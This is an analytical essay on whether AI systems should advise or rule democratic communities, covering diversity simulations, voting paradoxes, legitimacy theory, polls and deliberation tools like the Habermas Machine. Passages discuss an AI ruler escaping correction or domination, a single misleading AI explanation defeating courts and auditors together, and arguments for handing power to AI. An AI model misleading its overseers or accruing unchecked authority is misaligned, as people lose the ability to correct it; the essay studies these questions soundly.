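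Hong and Page's main evidence is a computer simulation. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran a version of it in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100, with higher values representing better answers. Each simulated solver has three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers 12, 4 and 5 checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 places and 5, repeating the cycle until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, each member starts from the best point the previous one reached, and they keep taking turns until nobody can improve on it. Over 1,000 runs, groups of nine random solvers reached an average value of 94.82, and groups of the nine best solvers reached 92.53. The random groups did better in 97.6 per cent of runs.

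The best solvers lost because they were too similar. On one ring, all nine of them used the numbers 12 and 4, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also published a theorem. A small example, simplified from one of Romaniega's, illustrates the idea behind it. Suppose a flood plan can exist in four versions, A to D, each better than the last. One planner can turn A into B and C into D, but can't improve B. Another can only turn B into C. The first planner is better on average, but an office of planners exactly like her would get stuck at B. Together, the two planners always get to D.

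The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the types of solver together always find the best answer and that no single type always does. Hong and Page compare a group that almost certainly includes every type with a group made up of copies of the best one. In Thompson's illustration, fifty solvers drawn at random from six types compete with the best fifty out of 10,000 random draws, who will almost certainly all be copies of the same solver. An employer could not assemble such a group from real applicants. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which two answers tie in value and solvers move between them without improving. Adding a condition that rules out ties fixes the theorem.

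The simulation doesn't use copies, but Thompson thinks it shows the value of randomness rather than diversity. When she repeated it, random groups again beat the best solvers, but groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group.

Daniel Kuehn argues in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that her mathematical objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he finds value in her point about randomness. Daniel Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defends the original explanation and asks for a clearer measure of diversity. The measure Thompson tested is crude. It treats a solver with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and a solver with 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though both can take only the same three steps. Her result is therefore weak evidence against diversity in a more useful sense. Her complaint about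 copies is harder to answer, because ability outweighed diversity when Romaniega replaced the theorem's assumptions with ones that exclude copies.

The simulation's result also depends on the kind of problem. On a random ring, a solver who does well on one problem will probably do badly on the next, so Grim and colleagues describe the best solvers as lucky rather than expert. They then made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill carried over from one problem to another. On these rings, groups of the best solvers did better than random groups. Random groups did better again when solvers could draw on a wider range of numbers. When members searched at the same time instead of in a relay, mixed groups of experts and random solvers did best.

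Conor Mayo-Wilson concludes only that Hong and Page's model shows that picking the best individuals isn't the right policy for every task, though it is for a coach who wants to win a relay race. In the riverside town, that is a reason to let the farmer with the fields upstream join the engineers' meeting, but not to replace the engineers with randomly chosen residents. Those residents would also have to agree on what makes one scheme better than another, as all the solvers in the model do.

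### Arrow's theorem and the discursive dilemma

Two other results seem to count against groups. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. He proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
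- The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Suppose five residents each give 2 points to their favourite scheme, 1 to the next and none to the last. Three rank the high wall first, the lower wall second and the buyout last. The other two rank the lower wall first, then the buyout, then the high wall. The lower wall wins by 7 points to 6. Those two residents then learn that the buyout would be a disaster and move it to last place. The high wall now wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which wall is better. Majority votes on each pair of options would avoid this oddity but can produce cycles.

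Arrow's theorem shows that every voting rule breaks at least one of these conditions for some sets of rankings. It doesn't show that groups usually choose badly, or that the problem comes up often. If the options run from cheap to expensive, and each resident likes a scheme less the further it is from their favourite on that scale, majority voting produces no cycles. The theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, and a town could ask residents how strongly they feel. It has no bearing on whether the engineers' flood estimate is correct.

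The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes on reasons as well as conclusions. Suppose three councillors agree to build the lower wall only if the flood risk is high and the fields upstream can hold the water. Ahmed believes both, Beth believes only that the risk is high, and Carol believes only that the fields can hold the water. Two of the three think the risk is high, two think the fields can hold the water, and two vote against the wall. Each councillor is consistent, but the council's majority opinions contradict each other.

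The council can vote on the wall directly, or vote on each of the two facts and build the wall if both are accepted. Suppose both facts are true, and each of 101 voters independently judges each fact correctly 60 per cent of the time. Only about 36 per cent of voters will accept both facts and favour the wall, so a direct vote will almost certainly reject it. Separate votes on the facts will approve it about 96 per cent of the time. A direct vote does slightly better when one of the facts is false, because it nearly always rejects the wall. It would also do better if residents judged the scheme as a whole more reliably than its parts. A group can therefore fail to use what its members know because it votes on the wrong question, and changing the question can fix this.

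### Correcting mistakes

Another defence of democracy is that it lets a society correct its mistakes, so the majority doesn't have to be right at the time. Anderson compares three models of democracy and prefers the philosopher John Dewey's, in which a society treats its policies as experiments. People in different positions know different things about how a policy is working, and they report it through discussion, protests and regular elections. Opposition politicians have a selfish reason to look for the government's mistakes, and a free press can publish them. Voters who know little about drainage can still notice that their streets have flooded twice since the council cut the maintenance budget.

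A government that errs more often can therefore do less harm overall. Suppose an elected council adopts a bad policy in 40 per cent of its decisions but drops it after four years, while an unelected board adopts one in only 20 per cent but keeps it for twenty years. The council averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 years of bad policy per decision, and the board averages 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Engineers might correct an AI system faster than voters replace a council, as supporters of delegation can argue, but only if someone notices the error and has the power to insist on a correction. A board or AI system that accepted criticism and could be overruled would keep much of the council's advantage.

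Correction works badly when the damage is rare, delayed or permanent. If the chance of a flood is 1 per cent each year, a council that neglects the river wall has a 96 per cent chance of getting through a four-year term without one. It may win votes with the money it saved. The opposition and the press can help by publishing engineers' warnings before a flood, but voters then have to judge a forecast rather than damage they can see. Voters may also blame the wrong people, which is one reason evidence about their ignorance still matters to this argument.

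### Repairing institutions first

Epistemic democrats conclude that a society should repair its institutions before replacing them. Landemore favours reforms that would involve more citizens in decisions. Goodin and Spiekermann compare familiar political practices with alternatives to find the combination that would best use what voters know. In the riverside town, the council could commission a second flood estimate from engineers who had not seen the first, invite landowners to propose sites, and hold separate votes on the facts before voting on the wall. It could also publish its forecasts so that opponents could check them later. These changes are cheap compared with a £60 million scheme, and the town could reverse them after a year.

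Even after better schooling, better evidence and open debate, residents might still be wrong about flood risk more often than right. In that case, the jury theorem implies that each additional independent voter would make the majority less reliable, and epistemic democrats would need a different reason for letting everyone vote on that question.

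## The case that citizens should rule themselves even if AI would rule better

If residents usually misjudge flood risk, their accuracy can't justify their right to vote on the flood budget. Some philosophers think this right never depended on accuracy, and that a town may run its own affairs for much the same reason that an adult may choose her own career, even if someone else would choose better.

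### Being right and being in charge

Estlund's nutritionist, who knows the best diet but may not impose it, illustrates that knowledge does not by itself give someone authority. Political authority involves giving orders that people have a duty to obey, and usually forcing those who refuse. If the chief engineer correctly works out that the town needs the lower wall, the residents have a good reason to build it, but this does not give her a right to tax them for it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", and Rost (2026) applies the phrase to AI in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

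A system that predicted floods perfectly would be in the engineer's position. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that power exercised through algorithms can be proper only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and belongs to someone with the authority to use it. Even if the system chose the right wall and applied the same published rules to every household, residents could still ask who put it in charge.

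The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. A resident who wants to keep her family safe should obey an evacuation order from a reliable forecaster, whether or not she understands the forecast. An AI system might meet this standard more easily than any official. But Rost points out that Raz limited his account to cases where people can still judge the authority's record for themselves. Residents can count the floods a forecaster missed, but they can't easily judge a system that plans the town's next fifty years, because they will never see how the other plans would have turned out.

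### What the proposals would leave to citizens

Proposals for AI government differ in how much they leave for citizens to do. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* first considers software that runs for office. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers built another, SAM, to run for office in New Zealand. Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could negotiate compromises or manage staff without supervision, though more capable AI agents would weaken that objection. Voters would at least choose such a candidate and could vote it out.

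The physicist César Hidalgo would replace politicians with personal bots. Each citizen would train a bot on her own opinions, and the bots would negotiate laws with one another. This would make direct democracy practical, since nobody has time to study every bill. It might also favour people with the time and education to train their bots well. Citizens would do even less under the writer Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", because a central system would infer their wishes from their purchases, searches and travel. But what people do on impulse may be a poor guide to the laws they want. Both proposals also leave out public argument, through which people sometimes discover that their first opinion was wrong.

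The most radical proposal is algocracy, government in which algorithms make the decisions. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything, knows what citizens want and disregards any preferences it judges unreasonable. People who value democracy only for its results would have to welcome a reliable algocrat, and he thinks they would even have a moral obligation to hand over power. Others value democracy because equal votes express equal standing, whereas an aristocracy ranks some people above others. Lechterman suspects that this argument may also fail against AI, because an algocrat would not be a person of higher social rank and all citizens would equally lack power.

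The philosopher Thomas Christiano's version of that argument has a stricter requirement, that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If the algocrat leaves a family's house outside the wall and nobody can follow its reasoning, the family can't tell whether it gave their interests equal weight.

### Decisions nobody can follow

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued against algocracy, or rule by algorithm, because algorithms can be opaque. He held that public decisions are legitimate only if the people subject to them can understand the process and take part in it. Algorithms that nobody can follow make both harder, so they threaten legitimacy even if their results are good.

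In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital, for example, withholds an explanation she owes to its patients. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the same sense, so Volkov concludes that the standards philosophers use for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms, and that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

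This criticism works best against a system that rules entirely alone. For now, people commission, build and switch on the systems that governments use, and those people have duties. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) applies the demand for legitimacy to anyone who makes substantive decisions about a system's design or use. When judges consult a company's risk scores before a trial, the company gains some power over who stays in jail, although it never went through the process that gave the judges their power. A council that bought a flood planner whose decisions can't be explained would likewise have to answer for buying it.

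Opacity is also a matter of degree. Coglianese and Lai observed that nobody can inspect an official's brain. But an official can give reasons that others can check against the file, and so can many AI systems. An AI system's stated reasons may be sound even if they don't describe how it reached its decision. Sound reasons could satisfy residents who only want to know whether the wall is a good idea, but they would not reassure those who suspect that the system has a hidden aim.

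### When the ruler is far more able

Rost asks whether an AI system vastly more capable than people could ever hold legitimate power, even within fixed limits. He sets six requirements:

- **Legitimacy:** the system's power satisfies some defensible account of political authority, which must explain why ability confers more than a role as adviser.
- **Accountability:** people can see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences.
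- **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down.
- **Non-domination:** people can effectively challenge and control it.
- **Subsidiarity:** it acts only where lower levels of government can't cope.
- **Resilience:** it does not collapse or do great harm under stress.

Democracies already give power to unelected experts. Few members of parliament could set interest rates as well as a central bank does, but they can read the inflation figures, question the governor and rewrite the bank's mandate. Rost finds that a superintelligent authority would structurally fail four of the six requirements. He thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's remit and making it more resilient. The other two arise because citizens could not understand the system's reasons or escape its domination, and he thinks they need new political theory.

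The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with someone, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave whose owner never gives a harsh order is still unfree, because the owner could give one at any time. By this standard, even a kind AI ruler would dominate people who had no effective control over it.

The usual checks on power might also fail together. Suppose a court, an auditor and the opposition each have an independent 80 per cent chance of catching an unlawful order. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But if all three must rely on the AI system's own explanation to assess the order, one misleading explanation might cause them all to miss it. Rost expects this sort of joint failure because every check depends on the same human capacity for oversight.

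He rejects any proposal that fails even one of his six requirements, yet he concedes that existing institutions do not meet them all perfectly. To compare arrangements fairly, he would have to judge how badly each one fails. His conclusion also depends on an extreme gap in ability, so it gives the town little reason to worry about software that awards grants for flood barriers.

### Authorising the decision

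Another argument for self-rule applies even if the AI would govern well and nobody has reason to fear it. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) approaches this argument through the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's plan for legislatures chosen by lot. Each would have about 300 members serving three-year terms and would handle one subject, such as farming or tax. Guerrero expects these legislatures to govern better and follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do, partly because lobbyists would gain little by buying a member with so little power for so short a time.

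Slater argues that if those were the only things that mattered, an AI system could have an even better claim. He imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. It learns everyone's wishes from surveys and social media, weighs them equally and can change policy at any moment. Politicians get used to adopting its proposals. When one of them defies it and the results are bad, angry voters decide in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

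Landru's laws are, by stipulation, the ones the public would favour if it were fully informed. Slater thinks they would still lack what he calls authorisation. An assistant who orders office furniture without permission wrongs her employer, even if he was about to ask for it. If he has told her to decide everything herself, she does not wrong him, but he may still feel that he has no part in his own affairs. Slater traces this feeling to autonomy. On the account he favours, being autonomous means deciding for oneself what is valuable and making the choices that shape one's life. Citizens under Landru would have good laws, but they would not have made those laws themselves.

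Slater argues that a single referendum would not be enough for voters to authorise Landru itself, because autonomy depends on many decisions over a long period. If the country voted on keeping Landru every fifty years, a citizen who turned 18 the year after one vote would be 67 at the next. Voters would also need to know something about the policies and the reasons for them. Not everyone would have to follow the full explanation, since those who did could explain it to the rest. But if nobody could understand Landru's reasons, the public could not authorise its laws. Slater would allow an AI system to draft laws that it could explain and the public could then approve. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly similarly set the question for a referendum on abortion.

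Slater assumes, without trying to prove it, that a nation can be autonomous in much the way a person can. Even if that is true, it gives little autonomy to people who lose a vote. If 60 per cent of the town votes for the high wall, the other 40 per cent must live with a wall they did not choose, as they might under Landru. They had an equal say, but they didn't decide the result in the way that a person decides her own career.

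The demand for informed voters is also hard for existing democracies to meet, since few people in them could describe this year's budget. Slater gives no exact threshold, so it is hard to know how many current laws would meet it. A vote on every law would not prevent a decision handoff either, because voters who approved whatever the AI system drafted would be in the position of Kokotajlo's child king.

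### What a people can achieve

The philosopher Sean Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. He objects instead that every form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

For example, if the town's residents voted to pay higher taxes so that the wall protected the 300 cheap houses, they would have done something generous together. If an AI system ordered the same tax and wall, the houses would be just as safe, but the residents would only have obeyed. Individuals could still take in flooded neighbours, but protecting the houses would no longer be an achievement of the town as a whole.

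Volkov's criticism of Danaher concerns what an algorithm owes citizens, so it doesn't address this objection, which is about what citizens lose. But a people that is free to do right together is also free to act cruelly again and again, and its victims may not want to wait for the majority to improve. Lechterman describes a related loss. Citizens might feel alienated from a society whose rules did not come from them, even if the rules served their interests. He thinks many would accept that in exchange for much less injustice, and the families in the 300 houses might well be among them.

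### The replies

Brennan can avoid much of this dispute because his competence principle only denies power to the incompetent. It especially challenges the term "self-rule", since a voter who misjudges the flood risk endangers her neighbours as well as herself. But denying power to incompetent voters does not give it to an AI system, which would still need some claim to rule, and residents would need evidence of its competence and good faith.

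Bentham's Bulldog suspects that political participation is valuable only for its results. He points out that people already elect representatives instead of voting on every law, and that they do not let children vote. Nor, he argues, does anyone think researchers need approval from people who know nothing about cancer before deciding which treatments to develop. But people keep or regain some control in each of these cases, since voters can dismiss a representative, children grow up, and patients can refuse treatment. An AI representative that voters could understand and dismiss would meet most of Slater's demands. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could take power back from AI, and less of it is about whether AI may ever hold power.

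Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that an AI system with better moral judgement than people would recognise if self-rule mattered, and would let them govern themselves. But their self-rule would still depend on the AI's judgement, just as the freedom of Pettit's slave depends on her owner's conscience.

His boldest reply concerns digital minds, conscious beings that might one day run on computers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that these minds could outnumber people by a quadrillion to one, though he warns readers not to take the figure literally. If people keep all the power, they may ignore the interests of nearly everyone who ever lives. He calculates that handing power to AI would, in expectation, benefit at least billions of beings for each person who lost a political voice. To soften the loss, he would let people keep control of the solar system while AI decided what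 to do with most of the rest of space.

The calculation holds only if digital minds are possible and AI rulers would care for them better than people would. It is also hard to reconcile with Bentham's Bulldog's claim that participation matters only for its results. If excluding digital minds from politics is a wrong in itself, so is excluding people. If only results matter, people could deny digital minds the vote and still treat them well. Bentham's Bulldog can answer that people left in charge probably would not treat them well, and that neglect of their welfare is the main danger and far worse than losing a vote. His proposal to give digital minds political rights would enlarge the electorate, as earlier extensions of the vote did, and it does not depend on the claim that the better judge should rule.

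### What people tell pollsters

In a 2021 IE University survey cited by Lechterman, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, but only 31 per cent of British respondents did.

Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a more recent poll of 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39, conducted in the autumn of 2025 and sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), the pollster first told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. Forty-one per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. The introduction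 probably raised support, because it reminded people of government's failings and mentioned none of AI's.

The newest international figures come from Global Dialogues, a survey run by a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project. Its ninth round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. When asked how they would most like their community's decisions to be made, 49.7 per cent wanted AI to help them understand the issues while they decided, 8.4 per cent wanted a human to decide on their behalf, and 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to do so. 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. Participants joined online, 67 per cent of them were under 35, and the organisation does not claim that they represent their countries.

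In the same round, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. If the same people answered both questions, at least nine in ten of those who rated AI above their representatives did not choose to have it decide for their community. They seem to accept something like Estlund's distinction. The sixth round, summarised in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, showed a similar split. In that round, 38 per cent thought AI could decide better than their representatives, but about eight in ten wanted AI systems to ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings.

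Some summaries make AI sound more popular than the survey answers show. In Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58 per cent of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so, and only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent trust chatbots more than elected representatives, but the survey figure is the share who trusted chatbots at all. The low trust in AI companies matters because a company would probably build and maintain any AI government.

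### Why approval is not legitimacy

Even if an overwhelming majority in a poll supported AI rule, that would not show that AI had a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish descriptive legitimacy, the public's belief that someone is entitled to power, from normative legitimacy, which requires that belief to be true. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light. People may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because software looks objective and companies often keep its workings secret. People also stop questioning institutions that become part of daily life. By the same reasoning, the 3.7 per cent figure can't show that AI rule would be illegitimate. A poll also isn't authorisation in Slater's sense, because people answering a hypothetical question aren't making a binding decision.

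Approval still matters in practice because a government needs people who lose a vote to accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent in an experiment with 181 American online workers. AI did not make the decisions. Participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and then learned that each result had gone against them.

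The researchers compared four groups of 42 to 48 people. One group had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Another saw a display that placed other people along a scale of predicted support for each proposal, and heard recordings of those people describing their experiences. A third group did both, and the fourth did neither.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The display did not measurably change opinions on the policies. Among people who had been interviewed, it raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these participants felt more invested and took defeat harder. However, they recruited the people without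 interviews separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The researchers had also fixed every result by showing each participant real profiles selected to make the crowd appear to disagree with that participant. One person who had not seen the display complained, correctly, that the process was rigged. Another, who had seen it, doubted the percentages until hearing a recording of their own interview convinced them that the profiles were real.

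## The case for AI as adviser and mediator

Many researchers share the most popular view in the Global Dialogues survey, that AI should help people understand the issues but leave the decisions to them. They see a third option besides rule by a superintelligent system and government by people as they are now, which is government by people with much better tools. More limited AI systems could help a society find agreement, notice its mistakes and plan ahead. A society made wiser this way might also take fewer reckless gambles with more powerful AI.

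In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) introduce a handbook of 34 chapters on how this could work. They ask how people should use AI and on whose terms, since courts and agencies already use it. They think it is too simple to ask whether AI is good or bad for democracy.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, would let AI summarise intelligence reports for a president, find comparable cases for a judge and perhaps settle routine traffic offences. People would have the final say over the core functions of the state. They would also answer for any decision they based on AI advice, and citizens could appeal against such decisions. Schmidt thinks government by AI, like government by experts, wrongly treats every political decision as a technical one.

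### The Habermas Machine

A mediator helps people who disagree to find something they can all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. If five residents used it to discuss buying out the 300 houses, they would go through these steps:

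1. Each resident privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. One language model turns the five paragraphs into many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank those statements, judging by that resident's paragraph.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the residents see the statements that do best.
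5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the residents vote again.

The predicted rankings can form a cycle, as the town's rankings of its three flood schemes did. The Schulze method, a voting rule that suits this task, compares the statements in pairs. If three of them form a cycle, it in effect ignores the narrowest majority. Suppose that among nine people statement A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method ignores C's win over A and picks A, although five of the nine people prefer C to A. It would need a tie-break for the town's cycle because all three majorities are equal.

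In 75 of the test groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and a skilled one might have won. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two-thirds of the time.

Opinions also moved closer together. In one set of trials, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge, so the mediation seems to have made a difference. The machine did not simply side with the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of about 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

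Tessler and his colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent during the assembly, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

These trials measured approval and agreement, not accuracy, and the machine does not check facts. If all five residents believed that a "hundred-year flood" could not happen for another century, their group statement would probably repeat the mistake, and they might strongly endorse it.

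*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system designed to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, because Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without agreeing with every view in it.

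### Larger groups and live discussions

The original machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and newer models can read far more text at once. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest how such a system might serve 1,000 residents, though the proposal still needs testing. The system would divide residents into 100 virtual tables of ten and look for common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables into ten clusters of ten, and finally combine the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking a single statement drawn directly from 1,000 opinions.

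Even with such a system, people have limited time to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. These would save time much as Hidalgo's personal bots would, but they would also move some of the deliberation from people to AI.

Other researchers have put AI into live discussions. Two experiments used a hidden profile, a task in which a group can find the best option only if each member shares facts the others don't have. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Groups helped by GPT-4o shared more information, but neither the AI nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

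*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with GPT-5. Three strangers in an online chat had to choose the best of three applicants for an academic job. For each applicant, each person saw four ratings that everyone saw and two that nobody else saw. The right choice was the applicant with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each message, GPT-5, which never saw the ratings, judged whether it would help to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for a neglected applicant.

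Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed on the right applicant. When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) did, and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately. But a group counted as right only if all three members voted for the right applicant, and groups with help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore have come from getting the last member to agree, not from finding a better answer. The difference from Alsobay's result could be due to the newer model, the design of the help or the task.

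### Tools for reasoning together

Forethought, where Bentham's Bulldog wrote his case for handing over control, has also published plans for AI that would leave people in charge. Cotton-Barratt's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers tools for collective epistemics (how a society forms and checks its beliefs), personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination and assurance.

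Longterm Wiki's *Design Sketches for Collective Epistemics* names five tools of the first kind. If a leaflet claimed that the lower wall would double the town's insurance premiums, provenance tracing would follow the claim to its origin, perhaps a blog post about a different river. "Community notes for everything" would add the missing context wherever the claim appeared. Rhetoric highlighting would mark loaded language, and reliability tracking would show how accurate the leaflet author's earlier claims had been. "Epistemic virtue evals" would test AI systems for qualities such as honesty.

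In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that such tools would reward honesty. Suppose a candidate gains 2 percentage points in the polls by making a false claim, but loses 5 if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, she can expect to gain 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1 point by lying. If AI raises the chance to 60 per cent, she can expect to lose 1 point. This works only if voters see the correction and care about it. Whoever calculates reliability scores would also gain a good deal of influence.

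Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* also describes AI intermediaries that could handle secrets. Suppose the farmer would accept as little as £30,000 a year to let her fields be used for flood storage, and the council would pay up to £40,000. Each side might hide its limit, and the talks might fail. An AI system could learn both figures and reveal only that a deal is possible, but both sides would have to trust it not to leak their figures or favour the other side.

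*Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes these as early sketches and says the most useful tools may look quite different. For now they are hypotheses about what would help, with much less evidence behind them than the Habermas Machine.

### Checking politicians' claims

AI could also make it easier for citizens to check what politicians tell them. If a candidate for the town council says that her opponents halved spending on flood defences, a voter could ask an AI system to find the old budgets, adjust them for inflation and compare the claim with what the candidate said last year. The voter could then open the budgets to check the answer. In *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page argues that politicians who expect immediate checks like this would make fewer dubious claims.

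He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who researched political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search. This suggests that AI may help mainly by making it easier to check information, so more people might do it.

Software can also look for wrongdoing that no voter has thought to ask about. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched a project whose program, Rosie, searches legislators' expense claims for suspicious items and publishes the results. However, a government could use similar technology to watch its citizens. Page points out that East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants to monitor 16 million people, and that AI could do such work at a fraction of the cost. The benefits he hopes for depend on AI systems that serve individual citizens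 and give their makers little room to slant the answers.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better at the task, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations fell short in tasks that involved making a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

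A person who can overrule a good system can make its decisions worse. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no benefit claims and gets 900 right, and an official overrules it 100 times. If the system was wrong in 60 of those cases, the official corrects 60 errors and adds 40, so 920 decisions are right. If it was wrong in only 30, she corrects 30 errors and adds 70, and the total falls to 860. She helps only if she is right more than half the times she overrules the system. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors left to find.

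The systems in the meta-analysis are now old, but newer trials do not overturn its main result. The experiments by Alsobay and by Córdova and colleagues compared groups with and without AI help, and neither included an AI that decided alone. In the hiring task, a simple program with all thirty ratings could have counted the exceptional ones and been right every time. Córdova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which professionals developed product ideas. AI raised individuals to about the level of teams, but teams with AI did not do significantly better than teams without it.

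Supporters of the adviser model can answer that the program would first need the ratings. In real decisions, people hold many of the relevant facts, and some will share them only in a discussion they trust. The farmer's willingness to store floodwater is one such fact. When a decision depends on values, there may also be no "better of the two". If the system had the better record, the town's council could adopt its flood estimate unchanged and still decide for itself whether to protect homes before warehouses. But if supporters also want officials to review every technical judgement, they may have to accept more errors to keep that human control.

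### When advice becomes control

A council that always follows advice keeps little power. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in 1997 by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a manager has to choose a project, and some are so bad that she would never choose blindly. She picks her favourite if she has studied them, and approves her subordinate's recommendation if only he has. Suppose the town's council has time to study one flood decision in five properly, and its AI system has a well-informed recommendation in nine out of ten. The council keeps the right to make every decision, but the system settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of them, which makes this a decision handoff with the system as Kokotajlo's Grand Vizier.

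The model also implies that a better adviser gives the council less reason to study. Suppose the council's favourite scheme is worth 1 to it and anything else is worth 0. Let *e* be the chance that the system is well informed, and *a* the chance that the system's favourite is also the council's. A council that doesn't study can expect *ae*, so studying gains it 1 − *ae*. If *a* is 0.8 and *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain falls from 0.6 to 0.28. The council may then reasonably stop studying, although this gives the system even more real authority.

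*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to organisations that buy advice from commercial AI systems. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers approve every decision. The company that trained the system has also limited what the system will recommend, and the buyer can't renegotiate those limits.

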